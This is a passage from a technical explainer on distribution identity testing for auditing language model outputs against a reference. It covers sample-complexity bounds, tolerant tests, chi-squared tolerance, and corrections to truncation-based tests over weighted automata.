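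Valiant and Valiant have no simple explanation for the exponent 2/3, and found that intuitive arguments suggested 1/2 or 3/4 instead. Their chapter *Instance Optimal Distribution Testing and Learning* relates it to the lower bound. The hardest changes to detect randomly raise or lower each probability by an amount proportional to Q(x)^(2/3), and dividing by the same power tailors the test to these changes.

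### A peaked reference

Testing against a particular Q often takes far fewer samples than the worst case over all Q. Valiant and Valiant's test is instance-optimal, meaning that for every Q, no other test can do better by more than constant factors in the number of samples and in ε2. It needs on the order of A^(3/2)/ε2² samples, and never fewer than order 1/ε2. The sum A leaves out two kinds of token.

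The most likely token can be left out because probabilities add up to 1. If its probability falls by 0.05, the other tokens' probabilities must rise by 0.05 in total, so those tokens always account for at least half of the l1 distance.

The test also leaves out the least likely tokens, which have a total probability of up to ε2/16. The l1 difference on these tokens can be large only if P gives them much more total probability than Q does, and the auditor can detect that by counting them as one category. The test does this in a separate step, rejecting if tokens that should make up at most ε2/8 of the answers make up more than 3ε2/16. In the example, these thresholds are 1.25% and 1.875%.

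Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France. Q gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, 19 other tokens 0.005 each, and the remaining 151,623 tokens 0.005 in total. Only those 19 tokens count towards A. For m equally likely tokens with total probability w, A^(3/2) is w√m, which here is 0.095 × √19, or about 0.41. Dividing by ε2² gives about 41 answers, about a thousandth of the number needed for a uniform Q.

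| Shape of Q (ε2 = 0.1) | A^(3/2) | Samples, constants dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 151,643 tokens | 389 | 39,000 |
| Uniform over 10,000 tokens | 100 | 10,000 |
| One token at 0.5, the rest uniform over 1,000 tokens | 16 | 1,600 |
| "Paris" at 0.90, 19 tokens at 0.005 each, a thin tail | 0.41 | 41 |

The constant matters here too. If the probability of "Paris" has fallen from 0.90 to 0.85 and another token has gained the difference, the l1 distance is 0.1, and detecting the change with a 5% failure probability takes about 470 answers. That is still far fewer than the 195,000 needed for a uniform Q at a similar failure probability.

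An auditor can use far fewer samples by choosing prompts with predictable one-token answers, but the verdict then covers only those prompts. Long replies usually require many more samples because their probability is spread over a vast number of texts.

### A reference known only from samples

If Q is an earlier snapshot of a closed model, the auditor can't compute N Q(x) and has only a second set of counts. The optimal number of samples from each distribution is then of order

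max( k^(2/3)/ε2^(4/3), √k/ε2² )

*Testing Product Distributions* (Bhattacharyya, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2021) credits this rate to Chan, Diakonikolas, Valiant and Valiant. For the one-token answer, the first term is larger and gives about 61,000 answers from each model, compared with 39,000 when Q is known.

A collision test can handle this case by comparing matches within each sample with matches between the two samples, since

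Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² = Σ P(x)² + Σ Q(x)² − 2 Σ P(x)Q(x)

Common tokens produce so many matches that random variation in their number hides a small difference elsewhere. When Q is known, the auditor can correct for this by dividing by a power of Q(x) or by creating slots. Otherwise, the auditor has to use part of the sample to find the common tokens.

The first term of the rate comes from this extra work. The auditor draws M samples from the reference and gives each token one slot plus another for each time it appeared. This lowers the probability that two reference samples share a slot to about 1/M. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016) show that comparing the two distributions over slots then takes on the order of k/(ε2²√M) further samples. A larger M reduces this number, and the two steps need equally many samples when M is k^(2/3)/ε2^(4/3). Once M exceeds k, more slots no longer help and the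 second term becomes the larger one. With this vocabulary, that happens for reject thresholds below about 0.05.

### Lowering the failure probability

Majority voting over repeated tests, with its extra factor of order log(1/δ), is wasteful. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) prove that the optimal number of samples for identity testing is of order

( √(k log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ) ) / ε2²

For a large vocabulary, the first term dominates, so the number of samples grows only with the square root of log(1/δ).

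This matters to an auditor who tests many prompts. To keep the chance of any false alarm over 1,000 prompts at 5%, the auditor can divide 5% by 1,000 and set δ to 0.00005 for each prompt. If we drop constants and use natural logarithms, repetition would take about 386,000 answers per prompt, and the optimal test would take about 124,000.

The test based on the l1 distance between the observed frequencies and Q reaches this rate, because changing one answer moves that distance by at most 2/N. The collision test doesn't, because it counts matching pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of a token's count. A model that matches Q exactly will occasionally give the same token many times and produce a very large total.

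### Tolerance at no extra cost

An accept threshold of exactly zero is impractical because even an honest server's probabilities vary slightly. Every identity test has some tolerance, since by the coupling argument used earlier, an l1 distance well below 1/N hardly changes the probability that a test on N answers accepts. But with 39,000 answers, 1/N is only 0.000026.

The collision test tolerates more. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016) guarantee that it accepts whenever Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² is at most ε2²/(2k), which holds for any P within an l1 distance of ε2/√(2k), or about 0.00018 in the example. The tolerance is small because squaring gives more weight to a difference concentrated on one token. If a single token gains 0.018 percentage points of probability, taken from all the others, the l1 distance is 0.00036 and the expected number of matches reaches the halfway cut-off.

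Canonne and colleagues reduce this effect by scaling down the contribution of tokens whose probabilities seem to differ a lot. Their test keeps the order √k/ε2² for accept thresholds up to

ε1 = min( 1/√k, ε2/k^(1/4) )

The best previously known value was ε2/√k. For the one-token answer, the accept threshold rises from about 0.00026 to 0.0026, again up to constants. At an l1 distance of 0.0026, no event's probability can differ between P and Q by more than 0.13 percentage points. An auditor who wants to accept larger differences needs more samples.

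## Accepting a near match: what tolerance costs

For a one-token answer from a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, with a reject threshold of 0.1, raising the accept threshold from zero to 0.05 raises the number of samples from about 39,000 to between 360,000 and 3.8 million, leaving out constant factors. These figures come from a theorem of Canonne and colleagues. If r stands for ε1/ε2², identity testing with tolerance takes on the order of

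√k/ε2² + C × max(r, r²)

samples, where C lies between k/log k and k. The expression √k/ε2² is the cost of testing for an exact match, and C × max(r, r²) is the extra cost of tolerance. Canonne and colleagues give a test that achieves C = k and prove that no test can bring C below k/log k. Their bounds therefore differ by at most a factor of log k, which is about 12 here.

### How the cost grows with the accept threshold

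The table keeps the reject threshold at 0.1 and uses natural logarithms.

| Accept threshold ε1 | r | Samples if C = k/log k | Samples if C = k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 40,000 | 54,000 |
| 0.0026 | 0.26 | 42,000 | 78,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 52,000 | 190,000 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 90,000 | 650,000 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 150,000 | 1.4 million |
| 0.05 | 5 | 360,000 | 3.8 million |

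When the accept threshold ε1 is at most about 0.0026, tolerance no more than doubles the total number of samples, which is why the previous section describes it as free. The number of extra samples grows in proportion to ε1 until ε1 reaches ε2², or 0.01. Beyond that, it grows with the square of ε1, so doubling ε1 quadruples it.

The number of extra samples that tolerance requires depends on r, not on the ratio ε1/ε2. Thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1 have the same ratio as 0.15 and 0.3, but tolerance requires nine times as many extra samples for the smaller pair. Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.1 have the same r as 0.09 and 0.3, and tolerance requires the same number of extra samples for both. An auditor who can triple the reject threshold can therefore raise the accept threshold ninefold without needing more extra samples. The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 used in earlier examples would take between 20,000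 and 190,000 samples.

The formula doesn't apply when ε1 is very close to ε2, because the cost then grows without limit as the gap closes.

If the auditor knows Q only through samples, the number of samples needed to test for an exact match rises to the two-sample rate, here 61,000, but the number added by tolerance keeps the same form. With an accept threshold of 0.05, the auditor then needs a total of about 380,000 to 3.9 million samples from each model. Once the tolerance is substantial, having only samples from the reference hardly matters, provided the auditor can draw enough of them.

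### Why a near model can look like a distant one

Suppose Q is uniform over the vocabulary, and compare two models. The distant model makes half the tokens 10% more likely and the other half 10% less likely, so its l1 distance from Q is 0.1. The near model matches Q on 99% of the tokens, doubles the probability of another 0.5%, and never produces the remaining 0.5%. Its l1 distance is 0.01.

The collision test can't distinguish these two models, because the expected number of matching pairs among 39,000 answers is 5,065 for both. Any cut-off that rejects the distant model will reject the near one about as often. Counting matching triples doesn't help, because their expected number is also the same. The models first differ in the expected number of matching groups of four, which is 29.3 for the distant model and 29.6 for the near one, a difference far too small to detect.

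This example also shows where r comes from. A change of size ε2 spread evenly over all k tokens adds ε2²/k to the probability that two answers match. A change of size ε1 made by doubling the probability of some tokens and removing others adds ε1/k. The two are equal when ε1 = ε2², which is when r = 1. Concentrated changes produce many more matches for their size, so a test that must accept them has to distinguish extra matches that come from a few tokens from those that come from all of them. This requires enough answers for individual tokens to appear repeatedly, which takes nearly k answers.

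### A test that discounts large changes

Canonne and colleagues' test works as follows when N is at least k:

1. Divide the outcomes into slots, as in Goldreich's method, so that no slot is very likely under Q. At most 2k slots are enough.
2. Draw two batches of about N samples from P and two from Q. An auditor who knows Q can generate its samples on a computer.
3. Count how often each slot x appears in the first batch from each model. If the counts are a(x) and b(x), set the scale f(x) to the largest of (a(x) + b(x))/(N/k), |a(x) − b(x)|/√(N/k) and 1.
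4. Use the counts n(x) and m(x) from the second batches to compute Z = Σ [ (n(x) − m(x))² − n(x) − m(x) ] / f(x).
5. Reject if Z is at least c × min( N^(3/2) ε2/√k, N²ε2²/k ), where c is a constant that the paper leaves unspecified.

As in the exact tests, subtracting the counts cancels random fluctuation on average, so the numerator averages N²(P(x) − Q(x))². Using separate batches makes the scale independent of the numerator. Earlier tests either took the scale from Q or used the same samples for the scale and the numerator.

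Dividing by an estimate of P(x) + Q(x) is standard and prevents noise in common tokens from dominating the sum. The new step, dividing by an estimate of |P(x) − Q(x)|, makes the contribution of a token whose probability has changed a lot grow in proportion to the change instead of its square.

With about 607,000 samples, which is four times k, the distant model from the previous example has an average Z of about 12,000 if the scales are estimated accurately. A near model that moves half a percentage point of probability onto a single token is at an l1 distance of 0.01. With only the standard scale, its average Z would also be about 12,000, and drawing more samples would never separate the two models. The extra scaling halves the near model's value to about 6,000, and the gap widens as N grows.

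In general, when N is above k, Z averages at most order N^(3/2) ε1/√k for a model within ε1 of Q. For a model at distance ε2, it averages at least order N²ε2²/k, as long as N is below k/ε2². The distant model therefore has the larger average once N exceeds k r². When N is below k, the test uses only the standard scale, and the near model's average is at most order Nε1, so the distant model has the larger average once N exceeds k r. Together, the two cases give the factor max(r, r²).

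The cut-off depends on N, k and ε2 but not on ε1, so the auditor doesn't need to set the tolerance in advance. The same test becomes more tolerant as the number of samples grows. With a reject threshold of 0.1, a million samples give an accept threshold of about 0.026, and four million give about 0.05, again ignoring constants. The proof requires ε1 to be below some fixed fraction of ε2, which Canonne and colleagues don't specify. For a ratio ε1/ε2 as high as one half, the guarantee comes from methods that estimate the distance itself, described below.

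### Why no test can do much better

The lower bound generalizes the example of the near and distant models. It takes Q to be uniform and uses two families of random models, one near Q and one far from it, that produce almost the same data.

Each model gives every token the probability V/k, where V is a random number with mean 1, drawn separately for each token. The average of |V − 1| is at most ε1 in the near family and at least ε2 in the far family. With many tokens, the probabilities add up to almost exactly 1 and the l1 distance from Q is close to the average of |V − 1|, so small corrections are enough to produce valid probability distributions at the required distances.

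The auditor doesn't know which tokens received which values of V, so all the useful information is in how many tokens appear once, twice, three times and so on. These numbers depend on the moments of V, which are the averages of V, V², V³ and higher powers. In the earlier example, the two models have the same first three moments, so the auditor could not tell them apart by counting pairs and triples of matching answers.

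Canonne and colleagues match about log k moments, so the number of times a given token appears has nearly the same distribution in both families, with a TV distance of at most 1/(20k). The distances for all k tokens add up to at most 1/20, so no test can reliably tell the families apart.

It remains to find out how different the average of |V − 1| can be when that many moments agree. This is a linear optimization problem, and its dual (an equivalent problem with the same answer) concerns polynomials. The polynomial has to stay below the graph of |x| and above a flatter, lowered copy of it. Both graphs have a sharp corner at zero, and a polynomial of degree log k can't bend sharply enough to follow them closely. Canonne and colleagues use classical limits on how fast a polynomial can change to show that suitable families exist whenever ε2² is below a constant times

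ε1 k/(N log k)

Rearranging this gives N of order (k/log k) × r, and a similar bound gives the r² term. Earlier proofs of this kind covered only the case where ε1 and ε2 differ by a fixed factor. That case has a symmetry that makes the polynomial problem much easier.

The remaining factor of log k may arise because the test uses only the first two moments, while the best methods for large tolerances use about log k moments.

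### The k/log k result and distance estimation

Before 2021, researchers understood only the two ends of the range. Valiant and Valiant proved in 2010 and 2011 that when both thresholds are fixed, such as ε1 = ε2/2, testing needs on the order of k/log k samples. They got this result by studying how well one can estimate the distance between two distributions.

The obvious estimate, the l1 distance between the observed frequencies and Q, is too high for a perfect copy. An identity test can correct for this, but the same correction fails with tolerance because the size of the error depends on P. Fluctuations in either direction add distance for a token whose probability is exactly Q(x), but they cancel on average for a token whose probability is clearly higher. The auditor doesn't know how many tokens are of each kind, so the estimate becomes accurate only when N is well above k.

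Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance*, found an estimator that is optimal up to constants. It uses half the samples to check whether each token's frequency is clearly above or below Q(x). If it is, the estimator takes the plain difference from the other half. If it is too close to tell, the estimator replaces the absolute value |P(x) − Q(x)| with a polynomial in P(x) of degree about log N. Every power of P(x) has an unbiased estimate, unlike the absolute value near its corner, so the only bias left is the small gap between the polynomial and the absolute value.

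The resulting squared error is of order k/(N ln N), compared with k/N for the obvious estimate, so N samples now give about the accuracy that the obvious estimate gets from N ln N. Valiant and Valiant's estimators had achieved this rate only for N between about k/log k and k, because they used polynomials only for tokens with very small probabilities. Jiao and colleagues showed that estimation is difficult wherever P(x) is close to Q(x), whether or not the probability is small.

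When ε1 is a fixed fraction of ε2, as with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1, comparing their estimator's output with the midpoint of ε1 and ε2 takes on the order of k/(ε2² log k) samples. This matches Canonne and colleagues' lower bound, so the 360,000 in the table is the right order of magnitude and the 3.8 million is too high by the logarithmic factor. For smaller accept thresholds, their paper leaves the question of the extra factor open.

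More recent work avoids the extra factor of log(1/δ) that majority voting brings. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) gives a tolerant identity test that needs on the order of

(k + log(1/δ)) / (ε2 − ε1)²

samples. With a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, lowering δ from one in three to one in a million adds only about 13 to k, so high confidence is almost free. The price is that this test gives up the saving of log k, and its cost doesn't fall when the accept threshold is very small.

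*When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (Shi, Wang and Ma, 2026) restates the 2021 bounds as the smallest gap that N samples can detect. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this gap is of order k^(1/4)/√N for an exact match and √(k/N) with substantial tolerance. For a million one-token answers, these formulas give gaps of about 0.02 and 0.39.

### An uneven reference

As with exact tests, a peaked reference makes tolerance much cheaper. For a particular Q, Canonne and colleagues show that the cost is, up to logarithmic factors,

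(Σ Q(x)^(2/3))^(3/2) / ε2² + (Σ √Q(x))² × r² + k′ × r

The sums leave out the least likely tokens, up to a total probability proportional to ε2, and k′ is the number of tokens that remain. The part with the power 2/3 gives the number of samples needed to test for an exact match. The part with the square roots measures how hard Q is to learn from samples. For a uniform Q, the square-root part and k′ both equal about k, which gives the original formula.

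The table uses ε1 = 0.005 and ε2 = 0.1, so r is 0.5.

| Shape of Q | Exact match | Learning term | Outcome term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 151,643 tokens | 39,000 | 38,000 | 76,000 | 153,000 |
| Uniform over 10,000 tokens | 10,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| One token at 0.5, the rest uniform over 1,000 tokens | 1,800 | 130 | 500 | 2,500 |
| "Paris" at 0.90, 19 tokens at 0.005 each, a thin tail | 180 | 1 | 10 | 190 |

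The 180 for "Paris" is higher than the 41 in the previous section because this version of the formula includes the most likely token. Tolerance adds very little for this prompt, since only 20 tokens matter. The test that achieves these rates requires ε1 to be smaller than ε2 by a factor of order log(k/ε2), so it doesn't cover an accept threshold of 0.05 here.

### Tolerance in chi-squared divergence

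An auditor can keep the √k rate by promising to accept fewer models. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(P, Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x)

Acharya, Daskalakis and Kamath showed in 2015 that on the order of √k/ε2² samples are enough for a test to accept every P at a small χ² distance from the reference and reject every P at an l1 distance of ε2 or more. They wanted to test whether a distribution has a certain shape, such as a single peak. Their method fits a distribution of that shape to the data and then tests P against the fit. Since no fit is perfect, the test has to tolerate a small error, and tolerating it in l1 distance would have required on the order of k/log k samples.

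Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, worked out which kinds of tolerance are affordable. Like Valiant and Valiant's exact test, their chi-squared test checks the least likely tokens separately. For the other tokens, it computes

Z = Σ [ (n(x) − N Q(x))² − n(x) ] / (N Q(x))

whose expected value is N times their contribution to χ². A model that the test must reject gives an expected value at least 1.75 times the largest value allowed for a model it must accept, and the cut-off is at 1.5 times.

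In the paper's summary of results, the accept threshold for χ² is a quarter of the squared TV reject threshold. An l1 reject threshold of 0.1 is 0.05 in TV, so the test must accept whenever χ² is at most 0.000625. Any model that changes every token's probability by at most 2.5% of its value meets this condition. Its l1 distance can be as high as 0.025, about ten times the l1 tolerance that requires no extra samples. To guarantee accepting every model within an l1 distance of 0.025, the test would need between 120,000 and 990,000 samples instead of 39,000.

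The auditor loses the guarantee for models that change the probabilities of a few tokens a lot. In the example with a uniform Q, the near and distant models have l1 distances of 0.01 and 0.1, but both have a χ² of 0.01. That is 16 times the accept threshold, so the chi-squared test may reject the near model. Raising one token's probability by 0.0065 percentage points is enough to reach the threshold.

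The loss is greatest for tokens that Q rarely or never produces. Like KL divergence, χ² is infinite when P gives positive probability to a token that has zero probability under Q. Removing tokens is less of a problem. If a provider blocks tokens with total probability w under the reference and rescales the rest, χ² is w/(1 − w), so the guarantee still holds when w is at most about 0.06%. Chi-squared tolerance suits an auditor who expects honest copies to differ by small relative changes in token probabilities and doesn't mind rejecting a model that adds new outputs.

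Daskalakis and colleagues prove that tolerance in KL divergence already requires on the order of k/log k samples, even though KL is almost proportional to χ² when all relative changes are small. The two differ greatly when a change is concentrated on a few tokens. If one token out of 151,643 gains a tenth of a percentage point, χ² rises to about 0.15 but KL only to about 0.004. A test with KL tolerance must therefore accept many of the concentrated changes that make l1 tolerance require so many samples.

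The table below shows how the number of samples needed depends on k when the reject threshold in l1 is fixed. The l2 distance is the square root of Σ (P(x) − Q(x))², and the Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities.

| The test must accept if | Q known exactly | Q known only from samples |
|---|---|---|
| P = Q | √k | k^(2/3) |
| l2 distance is at most order ε2/√k | √k | k^(2/3) |
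| χ² is small | √k | k/log k |
| KL divergence is small | k/log k | k/log k |
| Hellinger distance is small | k/log k | k/log k |
| l1 distance is small | k/log k | k/log k |

The chi-squared saving disappears when the auditor has only samples from Q, as with an earlier snapshot of a closed model. It is available when Q is an open-weight model, because the auditor can compute the model's probabilities.

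Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a similar jump in sample count for sequences of L independent symbols, each with K possible values. Chi-squared tolerance takes on the order of √(LK)/ε2² samples when Q is known, while KL tolerance takes at least on the order of L/log L.

### Knowing more about the possible changes

Extra knowledge about P can greatly reduce the number of samples an exact test needs without doing the same for a tolerant one. In *Identity testing under label mismatch*, Canonne and Wimmer (2021) consider an auditor who knows that P is Q with its outcomes relabeled, for example after a mistake in recording the data. Testing for an exact match then takes on the order of (log k)² samples, or about 140 for this vocabulary. The test groups outcomes with similar probabilities under Q and checks how often each group appears, since any relabeling that puts P far from Q must move probability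 between groups. But a test that must also accept relabelings at a small distance from Q needs nearly k samples.

Shi and colleagues prove that if P and Q can be any distributions on the real line, no tolerant test can do better than guessing with any finite number of samples. Tolerant testing becomes possible if the events that best separate P from Q belong to a known family that isn't too complex.

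In their simplest case, each outcome is a number, such as a score, and the ratio of the two models' probabilities only rises or only falls along the scale. The best events then have the form "the score is above t". The test checks every cut-off t at once and rejects if the difference at any cut-off is large enough. For l1 thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, their formula gives about 56,000 samples from each model. This figure includes all constants and does not depend on the number of outcomes.

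If the assumption about the ratio is wrong, the test still accepts every model within the accept threshold with probability at least 95%, but it may fail to reject a distant model whose differences don't follow the scale.

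## From a fixed list of outcomes to texts of any length

The tests so far need a fixed number of outcomes, k. For a one-token answer, k is the size of the vocabulary, but texts of any length form an infinite list. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) proposes choosing a length that the reference rarely exceeds and running a finite test on the texts up to that length. Agarwal and colleagues' 2026 paper applies this to language models. The idea is sound, but the guarantee in both papers needs correcting. The test is also practical only for tiny alphabets or very short texts, because the number of possible texts grows so fast with length.

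### Weighted automata

Both papers use a weighted automaton as the reference. Each transition has a weight, and each state has a starting weight and a stopping weight. The weight of a path is the product of the starting weight of its first state, the weights of its transitions, and the stopping weight of its last state.

In an example adapted from the 2025 paper, the alphabet has two letters, a and b, and the automaton has two states. It starts in state 1 and can stop only in state 2, both with weight 1. In either state, each letter can keep it in that state with weight 1/4, and the letter a can also move it from state 1 to state 2 with weight 1/4. Two paths spell "aab", one changing state at the first a and the other at the second. Each has weight 1/64, so the text has probability 1/32. In general, a text of n letters that contains m a's has probability m/4ⁿ. The probabilities of all texts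 add up to 1, even though the weights leaving a single state don't.

When no weight is negative, the auditor can find the total probability by solving a system of linear equations. If negative weights are allowed, no algorithm can decide in every case whether any text has a negative probability.

### Why long texts are rare under an automaton

Let M be the matrix whose entry for each pair of states is the sum of the transition weights over all letters. Multiplying the starting weights by Mⁿ and then by the stopping weights gives the total probability of all texts with n letters. Powers of a matrix grow or shrink roughly like ρⁿ, where ρ is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If no weight is negative and the automaton has no useless states, ρ must be below 1 because the probabilities add up to 1. In the example above, ρ is 1/2 and texts of n letters have a total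 probability of n/2ⁿ⁺¹, which still shrinks to 0, though more slowly than 1/2ⁿ because of the factor n.

The simplest case has one state, which writes another letter with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1. The probability of more than T letters, where T is the cut-off length, is then 0.9^(T+1). A cut-off of 43 letters leaves out less than 1% of the probability, and a cut-off of 65 leaves out less than 0.1%. If the probability of length n fell only as 1/n², reducing the omitted probability from 1% to 0.1% would require raising the cut-off from about 60 letters to about 600.

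The 2025 paper also proves that automata can approximate any distribution over texts as closely as one likes in l1 distance. The proof takes a finite set of texts that together have nearly all the probability and builds a small automaton for each text. For a language model, this would require about as many automata as there are likely replies.

### The truncation test

The 2026 version of the test has three steps:

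1. Choose T so that texts longer than T have a total probability below ε/3 under Q.
2. Draw N texts from P, and reject if more than a share ε/3 of them are longer than T.
3. Discard the longer texts and run a finite tolerant tester on the rest, with an accept threshold of ε/3 and a reject threshold of ε.

The 2025 version discards long texts without checking how many there are, so it can accept a model that is far from Q. For example, if the audited model follows Q half the time and otherwise outputs a text longer than T, its l1 distance from Q is close to 1. After the auditor discards the long texts, the rest follow Q exactly except for the missing tail, so the finite tester accepts.

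### Checking the guarantee

Both papers define the task with a single threshold, where the test should accept if the l1 distance is below ε and reject if it is above ε. No fixed number of samples can achieve this. However, the guarantee in the 2025 paper's algorithm box requires rejection only when the distance is at least 5ε/3, and the test meets this guarantee once the tail check is added. Texts longer than T then have a probability of at most about ε/3 under each distribution, so they contribute at most 2ε/3 to the distance. If the total distance is at least 5ε/3, the short texts must contribute at least ε, and the finite tester rejects.

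The 2026 proof is meant to lower this to ε. It correctly shows that if the total distance is above ε, the distance on the short texts is above ε/3. But the finite tester only has to reject when the distance on the short texts is at least ε, so it may accept or reject when that distance is between ε/3 and ε.

The argument for accepting has a different error. The proof bounds the distance on the short texts by ε/3, given a total distance below ε and a tail contribution of at most 2ε/3. This doesn't follow, because subtracting an upper limit on the tail gives a lower limit on the remainder, not an upper one. With ε = 0.3, a model with the right share of long texts and a distance of 0.25 on the short ones should pass, but the finite tester may reject it, since 0.25 lies between its thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3.

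The tail check can reject much closer models. Let Q be the one-state automaton with a continuation probability of 0.9, and let ε be 0.3 again. The shortest suitable cut-off is 21 letters, which 9.8% of Q's texts exceed. A model with a continuation probability of 0.905 is at an l1 distance of only 0.04 from Q, but 11.1% of its texts exceed the cut-off. That is above the 10% limit, so with enough samples the test will almost always reject the model. *Distributed Simulation and Distributed Inference* (2018) gives an older recipe for exact matches that includes a margin. Q may have a probability of up to ε/3 outside the chosen set, and the test checks only that P has at most ε/2 there.

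Both papers also understate the number of samples needed, giving it as order √k/ε² + k/log k, with an extra factor of log(1/δ) on the second term in the 2026 version. The k/log k term is right only when ε is treated as a constant. For thresholds of ε/3 and ε, the bounds of Canonne and colleagues multiply that term by 1/(9ε²) when ε is at most 1/3, which is a factor of about 11 at ε = 0.1.

### The cut-off formula

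In the 2025 paper, the cut-off for a repeated pattern is log(ε/3) / log(1 − α), rounded up, times the cut-off for the pattern itself. Here α is the probability of stopping after each repetition, so 1 − α is the probability of continuing, which is the right quantity for the decay. The 2026 paper has the same formula with the spectral radius ρ in place of α, and multiplies the result by the number of states. But ρ describes continuing, not stopping, so the denominator should be log ρ. The two agree only at ρ = 1/2. For one-state automata and ε = 0.3, the results are:

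| Probability of continuing | Cut-off from the 2026 formula | Share of Q's texts beyond it | Shortest cut-off with a share below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | about 10^-23 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 81% | 21 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 98% | 229 |

The formula gives shorter cut-offs for automata that generate longer texts. With a continuation probability of 0.9, it sets the cut-off at one letter. Then 81% of the texts from a perfect copy of Q exceed the cut-off, so the tail check rejects the copy. The proof relies on 1/|log(1 − ρ)| being at least 1/ρ, but it is at most 1/ρ.

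The 2025 rules can fail too, though by less. When one pattern follows another, the rules add their cut-offs, but the proof that this works is left to the reader. Suppose a text consists of one or more a's followed by one or more b's, and after each letter the current run ends with probability 0.97. For ε = 0.1, the rules give each run a cut-off of 1 and the whole text a cut-off of 2. Each run has a 3% chance of exceeding its cut-off, which is within the limit of 3.3%. But the text is too long if either run is, and the chance of that is 5.9%.

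The 2025 paper gives a polynomial-time method for computing the total probability that an automaton with non-negative weights assigns to any regular set of texts, meaning any set that a finite automaton can recognize. The texts of up to T letters are such a set, so the auditor can calculate the exact tail for each T without either formula.

### A repair with one extra outcome

In a simpler test, the auditor treats all texts longer than T as a single outcome, "longer", and runs a finite tolerant tester on the short texts plus this outcome. This avoids both the discarding and the tail check.

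Grouping texts never increases the l1 distance, so a model within ε1 of Q stays within ε1. To see how much the distance can fall, let p and τ be the total probabilities of the longer texts under P and Q. Before grouping, these texts contribute at most p + τ to the distance. Afterwards, they contribute |p − τ|. The loss is therefore at most

p + τ − |p − τ| = 2 min(p, τ) ≤ 2τ

A model at distance ε2 or more is still at least ε2 − 2τ away, so the finite tester should use the thresholds ε1 and ε2 − 2τ. This requires only that ε1 be below ε2 − 2τ. The auditor can calculate τ from Q and doesn't need to know anything about P's long texts, because a model that writes too many of them differs greatly from Q on the extra outcome.

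This test can use the papers' thresholds for the finite case, ε/3 and ε. If τ is at most ε/3, it accepts every model within ε/3 of the reference and rejects every model at distance 5ε/3 or more.

Choosing T is a trade-off because a short cut-off narrows the gap between the thresholds, while a long one adds outcomes. The table is for the one-state automaton with two letters and a continuation probability of 0.9. It uses ε1 = 0.1, ε2 = 0.3 and the rate k/(ε2 − ε1)² given earlier, ignoring constants.

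| Cut-off T | Tail τ | Reject threshold for the finite tester | Outcomes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.098 | 0.103 | 4.2 million | 450 billion |
| 23 | 0.080 | 0.140 | 17 million | 10 billion |
| 28 | 0.047 | 0.206 | 540 million | 48 billion |
| 43 | 0.010 | 0.281 | 18 trillion | 540 trillion |

The best cut-off is 23 letters, even though 8% of Q's texts are longer. Raising the cut-off by one letter doubles the number of outcomes, and beyond 23 this increases the number of texts required by more than the wider gap reduces it. These texts average only nine letters, yet the test requires about ten billion of them.

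### How the number of texts grows

An alphabet of V symbols has 1 + V + V² + … + V^T texts of up to T symbols, including the empty one. That is 2,097,151 texts for two letters and T = 20, and about 6.4 × 10^51 for a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens and T = 10. The next table shows what these counts mean for l1 thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, leaving out constants and the small effect of the tail. The tolerant figures use Canonne and colleagues' lower bound.

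| Texts | k | Exact match | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 letters, T = 20 | 2.1 million | 16,000 | 190,000 |
| 20 candidates per token, T = 10 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 36 million | 440 billion |
| 151,643 tokens, T = 10 | 6.4 × 10^51 | 9 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^49 |

With the full vocabulary, each additional token multiplies the number of samples needed by about 140,000 for the tolerant test and by 389 for the exact test. Limiting each token to the 20 most likely candidates greatly reduces both numbers, but the tolerant test still needs too many samples to be practical, even for ten-token replies.

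The tail is a minor problem by comparison. An API usually limits reply length, so an auditor can set T to that limit and leave no tail. The list of possible texts is then finite but still far too long.

### Keeping likely texts instead of short ones

Most short texts are gibberish that Q almost never produces, so length is a poor way to choose which texts to keep. The grouping argument works for any set S of texts. If the auditor keeps S and groups all other texts into one outcome, the distance falls by at most twice Q's probability outside S. The best S is therefore the effective support, the smallest set that holds nearly all of Q's probability.

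Suppose a text has exactly 20 letters, each of which is *a* with probability 0.95 and *b* otherwise. There are about a million such texts, but the 1,351 with at most three *b*'s have 98.4% of the probability. Keeping only these cuts the number of outcomes by a factor of nearly 800 and lowers a reject threshold of 0.3 to 0.268.

*Distribution Testing Lower Bounds via Reductions from Communication Complexity* (Blais, Canonne and Gur, 2019) shows that when the reject threshold is fixed, the size of the effective support roughly determines how many samples an exact test needs. For example, the number of heads in n coin tosses has n + 1 possible values, but nearly all the probability lies on about √n of them, so testing for this distribution takes on the order of n^(1/4) samples instead of √n.

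This makes it possible to test many more texts, but not long replies. If a model has on average two equally likely choices at each of 50 tokens, the effective support is about 10^15 texts. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, an exact test would take around 370 million replies and a tolerant test around 40 trillion.

### Earlier tests for infinite lists

One can number all texts over a finite alphabet by length and then alphabetically, so a distribution over texts is a distribution over the natural numbers. Valiant and Valiant covered this case for exact matches in 2014. Their instance-optimal tester works for any known distribution on a finite or countably infinite list, and it handles the tail with a separate check on the least likely outcomes. The 2025 paper nonetheless presents its method as the first framework for identity testing over infinite discrete distributions, and describes earlier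 work as limited to finite ones.

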